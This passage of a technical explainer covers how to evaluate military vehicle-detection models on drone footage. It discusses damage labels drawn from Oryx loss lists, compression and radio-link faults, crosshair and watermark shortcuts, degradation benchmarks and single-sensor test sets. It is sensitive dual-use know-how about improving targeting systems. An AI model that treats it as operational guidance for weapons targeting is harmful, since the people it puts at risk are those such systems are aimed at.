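These categories mix damage with possession, so the totals understate how many tanks are damaged. For the 2022 version of the T-72B, the list shows 3 tanks as damaged and 39 as abandoned, but 26 of the 39 are tagged "damaged and abandoned". A tester who used only the totals would count 3 damaged tanks instead of 29.

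A vehicle's state can also change. Some entries read "captured and later destroyed", and Janovsky and colleagues expect many abandoned vehicles to end up captured or destroyed. Photographs can appear long after the event. Using data from WarSpotting, a similar project, Teagan (2025) attributes delays to safety concerns, poor internet connections and the time needed to verify pictures in *Forecasting Russian Equipment Losses Using Time Series and Deep Learning Models*. If a tester copies a state from a loss list onto drone footage from another day, the label may be wrong even though it was right for the photograph.

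Destruction also seems to make a tank's version harder to identify. Oryx lists 58 old Soviet tanks as "Unknown T-62", with no version given, and 53 of them (91%) are destroyed. Of the 260 T-62s with a known version, 186 (72%) are destroyed. Picture quality may explain part of the gap, because the unknown group includes no captured tanks, which people can photograph up close.

When testers compare two annotators' state labels, raw agreement is misleading if one state dominates. If two annotators assigned states at random in Oryx's proportions, they would still agree on 58.8% of tanks. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

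kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the annotators agree on 85% of tanks, kappa is (0.85 − 0.588) / (1 − 0.588), or about 0.64. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the labels are right, because both annotators see only the outside of the vehicle, and a shell can wreck everything inside while leaving only a small hole.

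Labelling errors distort scores most in small groups. Suppose a test set has 10 damaged but working tanks, and annotators wrongly add 5 wrecks to that group. A model that finds all 10 tanks and correctly ignores the wrecks gets a recall of 67% instead of 100%. Testers can mark uncertain cases and calculate the score twice, once counting those vehicles as working tanks and once as wrecks.

Oryx's photographs show only losses, which limits their use as test images. *Russian Tank Destroyed or Not Classifier*, a public model trained on them, sorts whole photographs into "destroyed" and "not destroyed". Its "not destroyed" examples are therefore mostly captured or abandoned tanks, not working ones in the field. Its developer also left out photographs with several vehicles. The labels may also be getting harder to check. According to The Insider's *OSINT project Oryx puts Russia’s confirmed losses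 in Ukraine at 4,390 tanks*, the list reached its host's size limit and Oryx cut data from the links to its evidence, which Janovsky said could complicate verification of old entries.

### Tests for damage

**Wreck-only scenes** contain no working vehicles, so every "tank" box is a false alarm if wrecks don't count as targets. The test set should include burning, day-old and months-old wrecks. If a model flags none of 20 independent wrecks, the 95% Wilson interval for its false-alarm rate on wrecks extends to 16%. A model that can't detect anything at the distance where the wrecks were filmed would also flag none, so testers should separately film a working vehicle of the same type from the same distance.

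**Before-and-after pairs** show the same vehicle from the same height and angle before and after an explosion or fire. A test range that uses old vehicles as targets could film them this way. The tester also needs to film a second vehicle that stays undamaged, because any change in its detections between the two dates must come from something other than damage, such as the light. The explosion will probably scorch the ground, so filming the damaged vehicle again on clean ground would separate the effect of the damage from that of the scorching. If the vehicle still works, the model should keep detecting it. If it is destroyed, a model that reports states should report it as destroyed, and a model that reports only working vehicles should draw no box.

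Testing a model on targets with graded damage shows where recall starts to fall. The grades might run from intact through lost outer fittings, a broken track and a missing turret to a hull broken apart. A cheap way to do this is to photograph one old tank from a fixed position while mechanics remove parts step by step, though this doesn't reproduce scorching or deformation. The grades need clear definitions. *Assessing the Benefits of Combining Advanced Deep Learning Techniques* (2026), a study of drone images after disasters, defines a destroyed building as "completely collapsed and irreparable" and a damaged one as anything from cosmetic damage to structural damage short of complete collapse. However, one of its prompts for counting damaged buildings includes an instruction to exclude buildings that "appear damaged", which may be left over from a prompt for counting undamaged ones.

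**Masking** covers individual parts of an intact vehicle in the image, such as the turret, barrel, tracks or engine deck. Covering four parts in every combination gives 16 versions of the image, including the original. Suppose a model finds 95% of the tanks in the original images, 92% when a patch covers the ground beside them, and 70% when a patch of the same size covers the turret. The patch itself accounts for about 3 points of the drop, and hiding the turret accounts for about 22.

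Masking only partly substitutes for real damage, because it hides parts of a vehicle, as a wall would, without bending, burning or scattering them. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* also separates the two for radar images, listing geometric deformation as a change in the target and occlusion as an effect of the environment. Training can also make a masking test too easy. *Military objects in military environments*, a public dataset, uses random masking on its images to make models more robust. A model trained on such images might pass a masking test because it has learned to handle blank patches, but still fail on a burnt tank.

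### Public evidence on vehicles and buildings

No public experiment appears to have measured a detection model's recall on intact, damaged and destroyed military vehicles in otherwise similar footage. Project Maven reportedly had trouble with turretless tanks, but the reporting gives no figures. *CarDD* (2022), which presents a dataset of damaged civilian cars, claims that models trained on undamaged vehicles "are no longer effective" on damaged ones. The claim is based on the cars' changed appearance rather than a measured drop in performance, and it seems too strong for minor damage such as a dented door.

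Research on battle damage has concentrated on buildings. The Defense Systems Information Analysis Center (DSIAC), a US defence information service, searched military and public databases to write *Machine Learning (ML) to Detect Battle Damage Using Satellite Images* (2022). The report starts with building damage in Syria. DSIAC also included work on natural disasters, hoping that the methods would carry over to battle damage.

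*Monitoring War Destruction from Space* (Mueller, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) tested a network that compared 64-by-64-pixel patches of satellite images of Aleppo from 2011, before the fighting reached the city, with the same patches on later dates. Average precision was 0.82 when the test set had equal numbers of destroyed and other patches, but 0.11 at the real proportions. In September 2016, only 2.8% of patches contained a destroyed building. A second program that also used neighbouring patches and other dates raised average precision at the real proportions to 0.33. A military test with equal numbers of working tanks and wrecks will likewise greatly overstate precision for places where wrecks far outnumber working tanks.

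These building studies also exclude some or all partial damage, which is the kind that matters most for vehicles. Mueller and colleagues used only buildings labelled as destroyed, because moderate and severe damage was not clearly and consistently visible from above. *An Open-Source Tool for Mapping War Destruction at Scale in Ukraine* (Dietrich, Peters and colleagues, 2024) included severe damage but dropped 5,614 moderately damaged sites, about a third of the 16,548 in its source. An equivalent vehicle test would leave out many of the damaged tanks that can still fight.

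A model can also recognise heavy damage but give it the wrong grade. *Automated Wildfire Damage Assessment from Multi view Ground level Imagery* (2025) lists destroyed houses misclassified by a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. The model described charring and collapse at one house but classified it as only "affected". Its recorded reasoning includes steps for whether the house is intact, whether the structure is damaged and whether only the surroundings are damaged, but no separate step for total destruction. The error may therefore come more from the choice of categories than from how the model interpreted the image.

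Damage is easier to identify in buildings than in vehicles because buildings stay in place and older satellite images usually show them intact. A drone crew rarely has an earlier picture of the same tank. Mueller and colleagues could also assume that a destroyed building stayed destroyed, so they extended each label to later images. Repair crews can tow away a damaged tank and fix it, so annotators have to check its state again in every new clip.

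## Compressed, noisy and re-recorded footage

Compression, a weak radio link or re-recording can damage a clear image of a tank enough that a model misses it. This damage, known as media degradation, complicates testing because the footage available to testers has often been compressed, transmitted or re-recorded differently from the footage the model will receive in use.

### From the sensor to the test set

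Suppose a small drone films a tank that is 24 pixels long in the image. If the view sweeps across the frame at 600 pixels per second and each exposure lasts 1/50 second, every point smears over 12 pixels. This motion blur occurs during the exposure, so it isn't strictly media degradation, but it remains in the footage through every later step.

An encoder then compresses the video for the radio link. Uncompressed colour video of 1,280 by 720 pixels at 15 frames per second takes about 332 megabits per second (Mbit/s). In *Hybrid Visual Telemetry for Bandwidth-Constrained Robotic Vision*, Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026) used the common HEVC standard to compress drone video of that size to 0.8 Mbit/s, about 1/400 of the uncompressed rate. An HEVC encoder divides each frame into blocks, predicts each block from its neighbours or from earlier frames, and stores only the difference. It describes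 the difference as a mix of coarse and fine patterns and rounds their strengths. If it rounds to multiples of 40, a pattern with a strength of 130 becomes 120, and one with a strength of 15 disappears. At low bitrates, the edges between blocks also become visible. Trukhina and Vashkelis show vehicles on which block edges and blur hide identifying details, but they tested only one video and didn't measure accuracy.

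The video link can also introduce faults. *SoK* (2019), a survey of drone security, names Wi-Fi and analogue radio as the two main technologies for live video from drones. On a digital link such as Wi-Fi, lost packets can damage blocks of the image or leave frames missing. The decoder builds most frames from earlier ones, so a fault can persist until the next complete frame arrives. If the drone sends a complete frame once every 60 frames, a single lost packet can spoil up to two seconds of video at 30 frames per second.

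On an analogue link, a weak signal appears as noise in the picture rather than as lost packets. In *AnalogDepth*, Amorim and Proença (2026) measured this noise by pointing a fixed drone camera at a plain surface and subtracting each video's median frame. They found strong horizontal bands and flicker in overall brightness, which are very different from the white noise (independent random speckle) that developers often add to training images.

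At the ground station, software draws a crosshair and telemetry text, such as height and position, over the picture. If someone records the screen, these overlays become part of the image. The recording may also have a different frame rate from the original video. For example, recording 25-frames-per-second video at 30 frames per second repeats five frames every second.

Before posting the clip, an editor may add captions and a watermark. The social-media platform then shrinks the video and compresses it again. Reducing the width from 1,920 to 1,280 pixels shortens the tank from 24 pixels to 16. The second encoder can't distinguish the block edges left by the first from real edges, so it uses some of its limited data on them. Finally, whoever builds the dataset extracts a few frames per second and perhaps saves them as JPEGs, which compresses them a third time. It's then hard to tell how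 much of the damage came from the drone's own link.

### Why small targets suffer first

A 12-pixel blur leaves the middle of a 60-pixel-wide target at full contrast. On a target 6 pixels wide, it spreads the target's light over twice the width, so a difference of 40 grey levels from the background falls to 20. Overlays also cover a larger share of a small target. A crosshair with lines 3 pixels thick covers about 10% of a 60-by-60-pixel target but 51% of a 10-by-10 one. Compression also degrades small targets more, because they consist mostly of fine detail, which the encoder's rounding removes first.

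*Spend the Bits Where the Tiny Objects Are* (Qi, Ding et al., 2026) measured the effect of compression on 1,610 civilian drone images from the public VisDrone benchmark. About 36% of the labelled objects cover less than 16 by 16 pixels. For these tiny objects, compressing the images to about 0.2 bits per pixel cut AP@0.5:0.95 from 8.72% to 4.58%. The score was already very low without compression, so compression is only part of the difficulty at this size. The researchers compressed each image separately, and a video encoder at the same bitrate might do better or worse.

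Some systems save bandwidth by running a detector on the drone and sending only the regions where it finds something. With a common confidence threshold of 0.25, this approach failed to send 41.5% of all tiny objects, more than were lost to compression and the receiving detector combined. Qi and colleagues' alternative weighs the number of correct detections expected in a region against the data needed to send it. It needed 42.4% fewer bits than a well-tuned threshold system to reach the same average precision for tiny objects, but 25.4% more to reach the same average precision over all sizes. A buyer who compared only average precision over all sizes would choose the threshold system, which is worse for tiny objects.

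### Clean files and social-media clips

A model tested on clean files may fail on footage sent over a live link. In *Task-Based Evaluation of Raw Radar Data Compression* (2026), a small network trained on uncompressed MSTAR radar images distinguished three types of military vehicle with 89.3% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 48.0% when the test images were compressed with HEVC, while guessing would score about 33%. The test used 300 cropped radar images, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to how much compression would hurt detection in drone video. Poor footage may also have contributed to the 45% accuracy on one Ukrainian video in *Beyond Benchmarks*.

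Training on social-media clips can make a model look better than it is. Drone operators tend to keep a target under the crosshair, so a model trained on screen recordings may learn to associate the crosshair with a vehicle. Suppose it detects 95% of tanks under a crosshair and 60% of the others. If 90% of the tanks in the test clips are under a crosshair, recall is 91.5%. On the drone's raw video, which has no crosshair, recall falls to 60%.

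Watermarks can reveal the class in the same way if one channel posts mostly tanks and another mostly trucks. A model could also learn to treat block artefacts as a sign of battle damage if the intact tanks come from clean press photographs and the destroyed ones from heavily compressed clips.

These examples are hypothetical, and it is uncertain how much real military models rely on overlays. But overlays do occur in research data. UG2 Challenge's *The UG2 Dataset* includes drone videos from YouTube and lists "annotations occlusion" among their flaws, which probably means that on-screen text or symbols cover some objects. To expose a watermark shortcut, testers need to hold out whole channels rather than whole clips, because clips from the same channel can share a watermark. Even that won't expose reliance on a crosshair that appears in every channel's clips.

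### Testing the link and the overlays

The most direct test runs the model on the same clip before and after transmission. The drone stores one copy on board, and the ground station saves what it receives. Annotators label the onboard copy, where targets are clearest, and software uses time codes to apply those labels to the matching received frames. Without time-code matching, a half-second delay at 30 frames per second would put the labels 15 frames out of place. If the model finds a target in the onboard copy but misses it in the received one, the link is the likely cause. If it misses the target in both, improving the link probably won't help.

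Testers also need to decide how to count frames that never arrive. Suppose a drone films 1,000 frames that show a target, 900 of them arrive, and the model finds the target in 720. The model's recall is 80% on the frames it received, but the whole system's recall is 72% because the lost frames count as misses.

*A real-time UAS hyperspectral anomaly detection system* (2026) describes a similar test on real drone flights. The team marked man-made objects in the pre-transmission images, then scored the data received on the ground, giving every lost pixel an anomaly score of zero. The lost pixels reduced accuracy slightly. The system flags unusual pixels rather than drawing boxes around vehicles, so the study is more useful as a test design than as evidence about object detection.

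A bitrate test compresses the onboard copy to several levels and runs the model on each version. O'Byrne, Sugrue and colleagues ran this test with YOLOv5 on 50 surveillance videos in *Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems* (2022), using five settings of the encoder's constant rate factor, from 22 (light compression) to 47 (heavy). Detection held up well to 37 but deteriorated appreciably beyond that, especially in poor light and with fast-moving targets. Retraining on compressed images improved F1 on highly compressed video by at most 1%, perhaps because compression had removed the detail the model needed to learn from. Current detectors may start to fail at a different setting.

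Test reports should give the frame size and frame rate with every bitrate. At 2 Mbit/s, a video of 1,280 by 720 pixels at 15 frames per second gets 0.145 bits per pixel, while one of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels at 30 frames per second gets only 0.032.

Measuring frame loss requires both the share of frames lost and the length of the gaps. A 30-second clip that loses 10% of its frames could be missing every tenth frame or one three-second stretch. The scattered losses would probably do little harm, but the three-second gap could hide a vehicle that was in view for only two seconds.

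To test whether a model relies on overlays, testers can take clean onboard footage and draw a crosshair on the tank, draw it on empty ground, or leave it out. The model depends on the crosshair if it finds far more tanks with the crosshair than without it, or if it draws boxes wherever the crosshair lies on empty ground. If only screen recordings are available, testers can fill in the crosshair or watermark with matching background, and edit a similar patch elsewhere as a control.

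### Severity ladders since 2019

Testing at graded strengths became common after Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C, a benchmark for image classifiers, in 2019. It applies each kind of damage, or corruption, at five severity levels. Michaelis and colleagues later applied the same corruptions to object detection. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) lists 15 kinds: three of noise, four of blur, and snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. This list only partly matches drone footage because it leaves out video compression, lost frames and overlays.

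Newer detectors still lose accuracy when images are damaged. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), the mAP of four detectors, including YOLOv11 and RT-DETR, fell steadily as the damage to everyday photographs increased.

*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors on drone images from two civilian search-and-rescue datasets, with nine kinds of image damage at three levels of severity. It set each detector's confidence threshold on clean images and kept it for the damaged ones. In simulated rain, the detectors lost at most 11% of their clean-image recall on one dataset. In the darkest images, none of the three found anyone on either dataset. The paper points out that an operator can't tell such a failure from a search of an empty area. The benchmark doesn't test compression.

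*COD10K-C* (2026) includes compression, but it tests models that outline camouflaged objects rather than drawing boxes around them. For one model, SINet-v2, the Dice score (the overlap between predicted and true outlines, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.734 on clean images to 0.636 with JPEG compression and 0.549 with motion blur. These drops depend on how strong the benchmark's designers made each effect, so they don't prove that blur is worse than compression in general.

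In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) warn that "severity 3" can mean very different amounts of damage, even within one benchmark. They recommend measuring how much each level changes the image. These measurements make the levels easier to interpret but don't predict how many targets a detector will miss. In *AegisBench*, simulated smoke and dust reduced contrast to almost the same level, yet YOLOv11's recall was 39.1% in smoke and 5.8% in dust.

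Blur length should be stated relative to the size of the target. Vinaykumar and Kamasani scaled it to the frame, so their strongest blur was 100 pixels long in one dataset and 16 in the other, although most people in both were of broadly similar size in pixels. In *AVID*, Raghavan, Rao and Sethu Selvi (2026) chose degradation levels to suit tiny targets, 68% of which are 8 to 16 pixels across. They didn't measure detector accuracy, but their test can damage the visible image, the infrared image or both, which would help show which camera a two-camera detector relies on. Its weakest noise setting is about 17 times the noise they estimated in the original visible images and 8 times that in the infrared ones, so the test doesn't cover slight noise.

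### Low frame rates and tracking

Detection finds the vehicles in each frame, and tracking matches detections of the same vehicle across frames. Low frame rates mainly harm tracking. A 7 m truck moving at 15 m/s travels 0.5 m between frames at 30 frames per second and 3 m at 5 frames per second. If a steady camera views the truck from above, its boxes in successive frames have an IoU of about 0.87 at the higher rate and 0.40 at the lower. At 2 frames per second, they don't overlap. A tracker that links boxes by overlap would then lose the truck even if the detector found it in every frame. Damaged frames can have a similar effect. *Autonomous UAV Navigation for Search and Rescue Missions Using Computer Vision* (2025) reports that occasional glitches on a drone's Wi-Fi link could interrupt tracking.

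The 2025 benchmark in *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* addresses this problem with 119 social-media videos. They last from 7 to 90 seconds, range in resolution from 480p to 4K and contain 58,897 labelled boxes. About 14% were filmed in winter. The researchers focus on rates of around 5 frames per second, because analysing every frame of a 30-frame video takes too much computing power and time. But they didn't compare different frame rates, so the benchmark doesn't show how much the low rate harmed tracking. They did test their tracker on smaller images:

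| Image width | MOTA | IDF1 | Identity switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 pixels | 51.4% | 56.9% | 471 |
| 640 pixels | 51.4% | 56.7% | 472 |
| 320 pixels | 51.2% | 56.4% | 510 |
| 160 pixels | 51.3% | 54.1% | 579 |

Multiple-object tracking accuracy (MOTA), also used in the fog tests by Pouladi and colleagues, is 1 minus the number of errors per true object. IDF1 measures how consistently the tracker keeps each vehicle's identity. Shrinking the images to 160 pixels wide raised the number of identity switches by 23% but hardly changed MOTA. If the score covers all 58,897 boxes, a MOTA of 51.4% means about 28,600 errors. Only 471 of these are identity switches, and the rest are detection errors, either missed vehicles or false alarms.

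A separate detector supplied the boxes, and the steady MOTA suggests they were the same at every image size. The table is therefore evidence that the tracker can recognise a vehicle again in a very small image, but not that a detector could find it there.

To measure the effect of frame rate, a tester could take video shot at 30 frames per second, make one copy that keeps every second frame and another that keeps every sixth, and score all three versions on the frames they share. A detector that analyses each frame separately would give identical results on those frames, so any drop in score would come from tracking. Detectors that combine several frames, like the three-frame YOLOv8 that van Lier and colleagues tested, could also lose recall.

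### Simulated and real faults

Simulation lets a tester change one fault at a time, but testing each fault separately can miss the worst failures because real faults often occur together. As a signal weakens, a drone may lower its bitrate, lose packets and drop frames within the same second. *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) found that, in simulated satellite-style images of ships, severe blur and noise together reduced average precision more than either did alone.

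Real faults are also unevenly distributed. *MonoRace* (2026) describes a racing drone whose camera cables picked up electrical interference, mostly during hard acceleration. Across ten flights, the share of corrupted images ranged from 8% to 75%. A simulation that corrupted frames at random, at the average rate, would reproduce neither the worst flights nor the link with acceleration.

Amorim and Proença compared real and simulated noise for training a model that estimates distances from drone images. They trained one version with recorded analogue noise, one with white noise, and one with artificial noise that had the same average mix of coarse and fine patterns as the recordings. On average over six indoor flights, white noise left the error unchanged, the matched artificial noise cut it by 10%, and the recorded noise cut it by 25%. Recorded noise may well work best for training detectors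 too, but the study didn't test any.

Simulated images can reveal a weakness without being realistic enough to fix it through training. In *AegisBench*, recall fell to zero in simulated darkness, and only 2 of 759 people were detected in 300 real night images. Training on milder simulated darkness raised recall on the darkest simulated images by 6 to 19 points but didn't help on the real ones.

Testers can sometimes produce real faults at controlled strengths. The UG2 Challenge recorded its ground videos at eight distances, using a camera set-up with a shaker table that ran at five speeds, including zero. For a radio link, testers could send a clean clip through the real transmitter and receiver while weakening the signal in steps.

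Even an unrealistic simulation could help choose between models if it ranks them in the same order as real footage does. Agnihotri and colleagues tested this with models that label every pixel of a driving scene. Average scores under simulated damage had a correlation of 0.759 with scores on real images taken in bad weather and at night, where 1 would be perfect. For individual conditions, the correlation was 0.867 for snow, 0.349 for fog, and 0.270 between simulated brightness changes and real night images. The average therefore seems much more reliable than the scores for fog or night. But the real images weren't chosen to show transmission faults, and some of the correlation may reflect stronger models doing better on everything.

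For drone links, the best evidence would come from running many detectors on the same clips after simulated and real transmission. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / [*n*(*n*² − 1)],

where *n* is the number of models. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in simulation and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on the real link, the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. That looks high, but a random order would do at least as well about 7% of the time. With ten models, the chance is below 1%. The simulated scores should also predict the real ranking better than the models' scores on clean footage do, because otherwise the simulation adds nothing to the choice.

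## Test sets dominated by one sensor or platform

Besides its radio link, a drone's camera, lens, image processing and usual flying height affect every frame it records. If one camera or one type of drone supplies most of a test set, the overall accuracy mostly measures how well the model works on that source, and a failure on the others can go unnoticed.

### How one source comes to dominate

Armed forces collect footage for combat operations, so the drone that flies most often supplies most of it. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* notes that a military may have plenty of overhead imagery from satellites or drones but very little of any other kind, because other views weren't useful on the battlefield. Getting pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles from a new angle is much harder than filling gaps in driverless-car data, where developers can go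 out and collect the missing images.

Research datasets can be just as narrow. One model of Autel drone took all 29,630 images in LRDDv3, a public set of thermal images of small drones, according to *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026). The paper reviews nine such datasets and traces how each stage of filming affects the images. A thermal sensor typically delivers 12 to 16 bits per pixel, which software reduces to 8. In most of the datasets, the software recalculates this conversion for every frame, a process called automatic gain control. Some cameras also sharpen the image or add false colours. Export rules keep many thermal cameras below 9 frames per second, so a recording at 25 frames per second can contain repeated frames.

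The way a drone flies matters too, because range affects a target's size in pixels and the viewing angle determines which surfaces the camera sees. For a vehicle as high as it is wide, filmed from the side, the flank's share of the vehicle's image is

cos *d* / (cos *d* + sin *d*),

where *d* is the camera's angle below the horizontal. At 10 degrees the flank takes up 85% of the image and the roof 15%. At 80 degrees the shares are reversed, so a model trained only on the first view has seen very little of what appears in the second.

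### The effective number of sources

Counting sources overstates variety when one is much larger than the rest. The effective number of sources corrects for this:

effective number = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …),

where each *p* is one source's share of the test set. Three equal sources give 3. Shares of 80%, 10% and 10% give 1 / (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 1.5. Replacing the two small sources with twenty that supply 1% each raises the result only to 1.56, even though the set now has 21 sources.

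Testers should calculate each sensor's or platform's share of the test set from independent clips instead of frames, because a drone that records 30 frames per second would otherwise count six times as much as one that records 5 for the same length of time. They should also calculate the shares separately for each condition, because three drones may supply equal amounts of footage overall even if only one flew at night.

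The measure treats all sources as equally different. Two drones with the same camera count as two sources, although their images may be almost interchangeable, and one drone that flew at five heights counts as one.

One type of target can dominate a test set in the same way. If 80% of the vehicles in a merged "vehicle" class are T-72s, recall for that class is mostly recall on T-72s.

### The Air Force missile test

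In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, said that an experimental target-recognition program performed well when it searched one sensor's data for a single surface-to-surface missile seen at an oblique angle. The program then received data from another sensor and had to find several missiles seen from almost directly overhead. Simpson said it was right maybe 25% of the time but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". Defense One reported his remarks first-hand.

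The 90% is the program's own stated confidence, not a 90% confidence interval, which would describe the uncertainty in the measured 25%. If the program had been right on 25 of 100 independent targets, the 90% Wilson interval for its accuracy would run from 19% to 33%. Simpson's figure describes a very poorly calibrated program, so raising the confidence threshold would probably not have removed most of the wrong answers. Later accounts are less reliable on the details. For example, HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* wrongly calls the missile surface-to-air.

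Simpson blamed the training data, which is plausible, but the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. With two settings for each factor, his account covers only two of eight possible combinations. Testing the new sensor at the old angle and the old sensor at the new angle would have narrowed down the cause considerably. The report also omits the number of images and whether the 25% is recall, precision or something else. It is therefore good evidence that a model can fail badly on a new source without any drop in confidence, but not that near-vertical views caused the failure.

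### Leaving out one source at a time

In a leave-one-source-out test, the tester trains a model on every source except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each source. The scores estimate how the model would perform on a camera or drone absent from its training data. If a score drops, the tester can't tell from it whether the lens, the processing or the flying height was the cause, because all of these change together.

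Testing a model on a source left out of its training is harder to interpret when that source supplied most of the training images. Suppose drone A supplied 8,000 of 10,000 images, and drones B and C supplied 1,000 each. Leaving out A removes 80% of the training data, so recall on A could fall even if the three drones were identical. The tester therefore needs a second model trained on 2,000 images that include some from A. The difference in recall between the two models on A's test clips then measures the effect of having no images from A in training.

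Lenhard and colleagues ran a harsher version, in which each model learned from only one dataset or camera. They trained five copies of the YOLOv8l detector to find small drones in long-wave thermal images. Two cameras, made by FLIR and InfraTec, filmed the Hamburg2 dataset at the same time. The scores are mAP at a lenient minimum IoU of 0.25:

| Trained on | CST | Hamburg2, both cameras | FLIR only | InfraTec only | LRDDv3 |
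|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CST | 74.7% | 73.2% | 75.1% | 54.3% | 1.0% |
| Hamburg2, both cameras | 29.1% | 68.5% | 69.2% | 61.9% | 0.2% |
| FLIR only | 27.7% | 60.9% | 62.5% | 45.9% | 0.1% |
| InfraTec only | 13.1% | 62.2% | 61.4% | 69.0% | 9.5% |
| LRDDv3 | 42.6% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 61.9% | 41.8% |

The two Hamburg2 cameras filmed the same drones on the same flights, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of the camera. On FLIR images, the model trained on InfraTec images scored 61.4%, almost matching the 62.5% of the model trained on FLIR images. On InfraTec images, the FLIR-trained model scored 45.9%, compared with 69.0% for the InfraTec-trained model. A tester who used only the FLIR images would have concluded that the cameras were interchangeable.

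It is unclear why the second direction is so much harder. The cameras differ in resolution (640 by 480 pixels against 1,024 by 768), optics and processing, and they had different positions and fields of view. Each row of the table comes from a single trained model, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Transfer between datasets was even more uneven for LRDDv3. Every model trained on other data scored below 10% on it, while the model trained on it did well on both Hamburg2 cameras. Lenhard and colleagues suggest that false colour may contribute, since LRDDv3 uses it and the other datasets are greyscale. But all the LRDDv3 images also come from a flying camera, and the scenes differ, so they could not isolate the cause. The amount of data doesn't explain why the LRDDv3 model transferred well, because LRDDv3 has only 18,460 training images, compared with 124,301 in CST.

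The LRDDv3 model's results also show why testers shouldn't measure a drop from a model's score on its own dataset. The model scored 41.8% on LRDDv3 and 76.4% on FLIR images, which would make a change of camera look like an improvement, but the score rose because LRDDv3 is a harder test. The fair comparison is with a model trained on FLIR images, which scored 62.5%.

Part of an apparent source effect can come from differences in how annotators draw boxes. Some of the datasets have tight boxes around the drone's body, while others include the arms and blurred propellers. On FLIR images, the CST model beats the FLIR model by 12.6 points at the lenient IoU threshold, but scores 43.1% to the FLIR model's 44.7% over the stricter range of 0.5 to 0.95. This is partly because the FLIR model has learned how that dataset's annotators draw boxes. Redrawing all the boxes under one set of rules would remove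 this effect.

The choice of training data mattered much more than the choice of detector. Scores on CST ranged from 13.1% to 74.7% across the five training sources, but only from 64.8% to 75.9% across seven YOLO models trained on CST.

### Giving each source equal weight

Giving each source's score equal weight in the average keeps the largest source from dominating the result. If three sources contribute 80%, 10% and 10% of the labeled objects in a test set, and a model's recall on them is 92%, 70% and 60%, its overall recall is 86.6%, while the equal-weight average is 74%.

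In the Hamburg2 test set, the FLIR camera supplied 14,251 of the 16,697 images (85%), so the effective number of sources is 1.33. The CST model scores 73.2% on the whole set, against 68.5% for the model trained on both Hamburg2 cameras. When the two cameras' scores are averaged with equal weight, the Hamburg2 model leads slightly, 65.6% to 64.7%. That gap is too small to prove that the Hamburg2 model is better, but the CST model's lead of almost 5 points came entirely from the FLIR camera's share of the images.

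At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the CST model missed 60% of the drones in FLIR images and 93% of those in InfraTec images. Its mAP of 54.3% on InfraTec images suggests that it drew boxes around many of the missed drones but gave those boxes confidence scores below 0.25. A separate, lower threshold for that camera might therefore recover some of them, but with more false alarms.

An equal-weight average estimates performance on a typical source, but three sources are too few to estimate it well. For recalls of 92%, 70% and 60%, the usual 95% confidence interval around the average of 74% is plus or minus 41 points. A source with 30 targets also counts as much as one with 3,000, so chance results in small sources have a large effect on the average. Testers should list every source's score and sample size beside the average.

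### Comparing sources at equal target size

One drone may get a better score than another just because it flew lower. Suppose a model has these recalls on footage from two drones:

| | Large targets | Small targets | Share of targets that are large | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 95% | 70% | 90% | 92.5% |
| Drone B | 93% | 68% | 20% | 73.0% |

The overall gap in recall is 19.5 points, but it is only 2 points for targets of equal size. Grouping targets by their size in pixels at the model's input separates the effect of target size from that of the camera. Flying drone B lower would raise recall far more than replacing its camera.

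On CST, detection varied strongly with drone size. YOLOv8l missed 34% of drones with a box area between 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 pixels, 45% of those between 8 × 8 and 16 × 16, and 71% of those below 8 × 8. It also missed 69% of drones between 32 × 32 and 96 × 96 pixels, although these should be easier to see. Lenhard and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of such large drones, which make up at most 1% of the labels. A dataset filmed mostly at long range can therefore produce a model that misses targets close to the camera.

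Targets of equal size may still differ in background and thermal contrast. In CST, the same detector missed 12% of drones in scenes with water as the background and 64% in scenes with buildings. It missed 38% of drones without thermal crossover and 65% with it. Matching targets on contrast as well as size makes the comparison stricter. *A comparison of target detection algorithms using DSIAC ATR algorithm development data* (Mahalanobis and McIntosh, 2019) graded the difficulty of thermal images by size and contrast.

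*Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* rescaled every vehicle to one common distance. This is a poor substitute for sorting targets by size, because enlarging an image can't restore detail the camera never recorded.

### The US Army's infrared image set

The US Army used one mid-wave infrared camera in one desert setting to film the database behind many published results, including those of *YOLOatr*. *Long-Range Thermal Target Detection in Data-Limited Settings Using Restricted Receptive Fields* (Poster, Hu and Nasrabadi, 2023) describes the filming. The camera overlooked a valley of dry scrubland from a slightly raised position. Each vehicle drove around a circle 100 m across for one minute, at ranges from 1 to 5 km in steps of 500 m, by day and by night. The conditions were favourable and nothing blocked the view.

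DSIAC distributes the images for developing recognition programs. Poster and colleagues consider them well suited to training but note that no separate test set shows the same vehicles in other conditions.

Circling shows the camera every side of a vehicle, but always from nearly the same height. Even a camera 50 m above the valley floor would view a vehicle 1 km away at a downward angle of less than 3 degrees. A good score on these images is therefore weak evidence that the model can detect vehicles in drone footage filmed from overhead.

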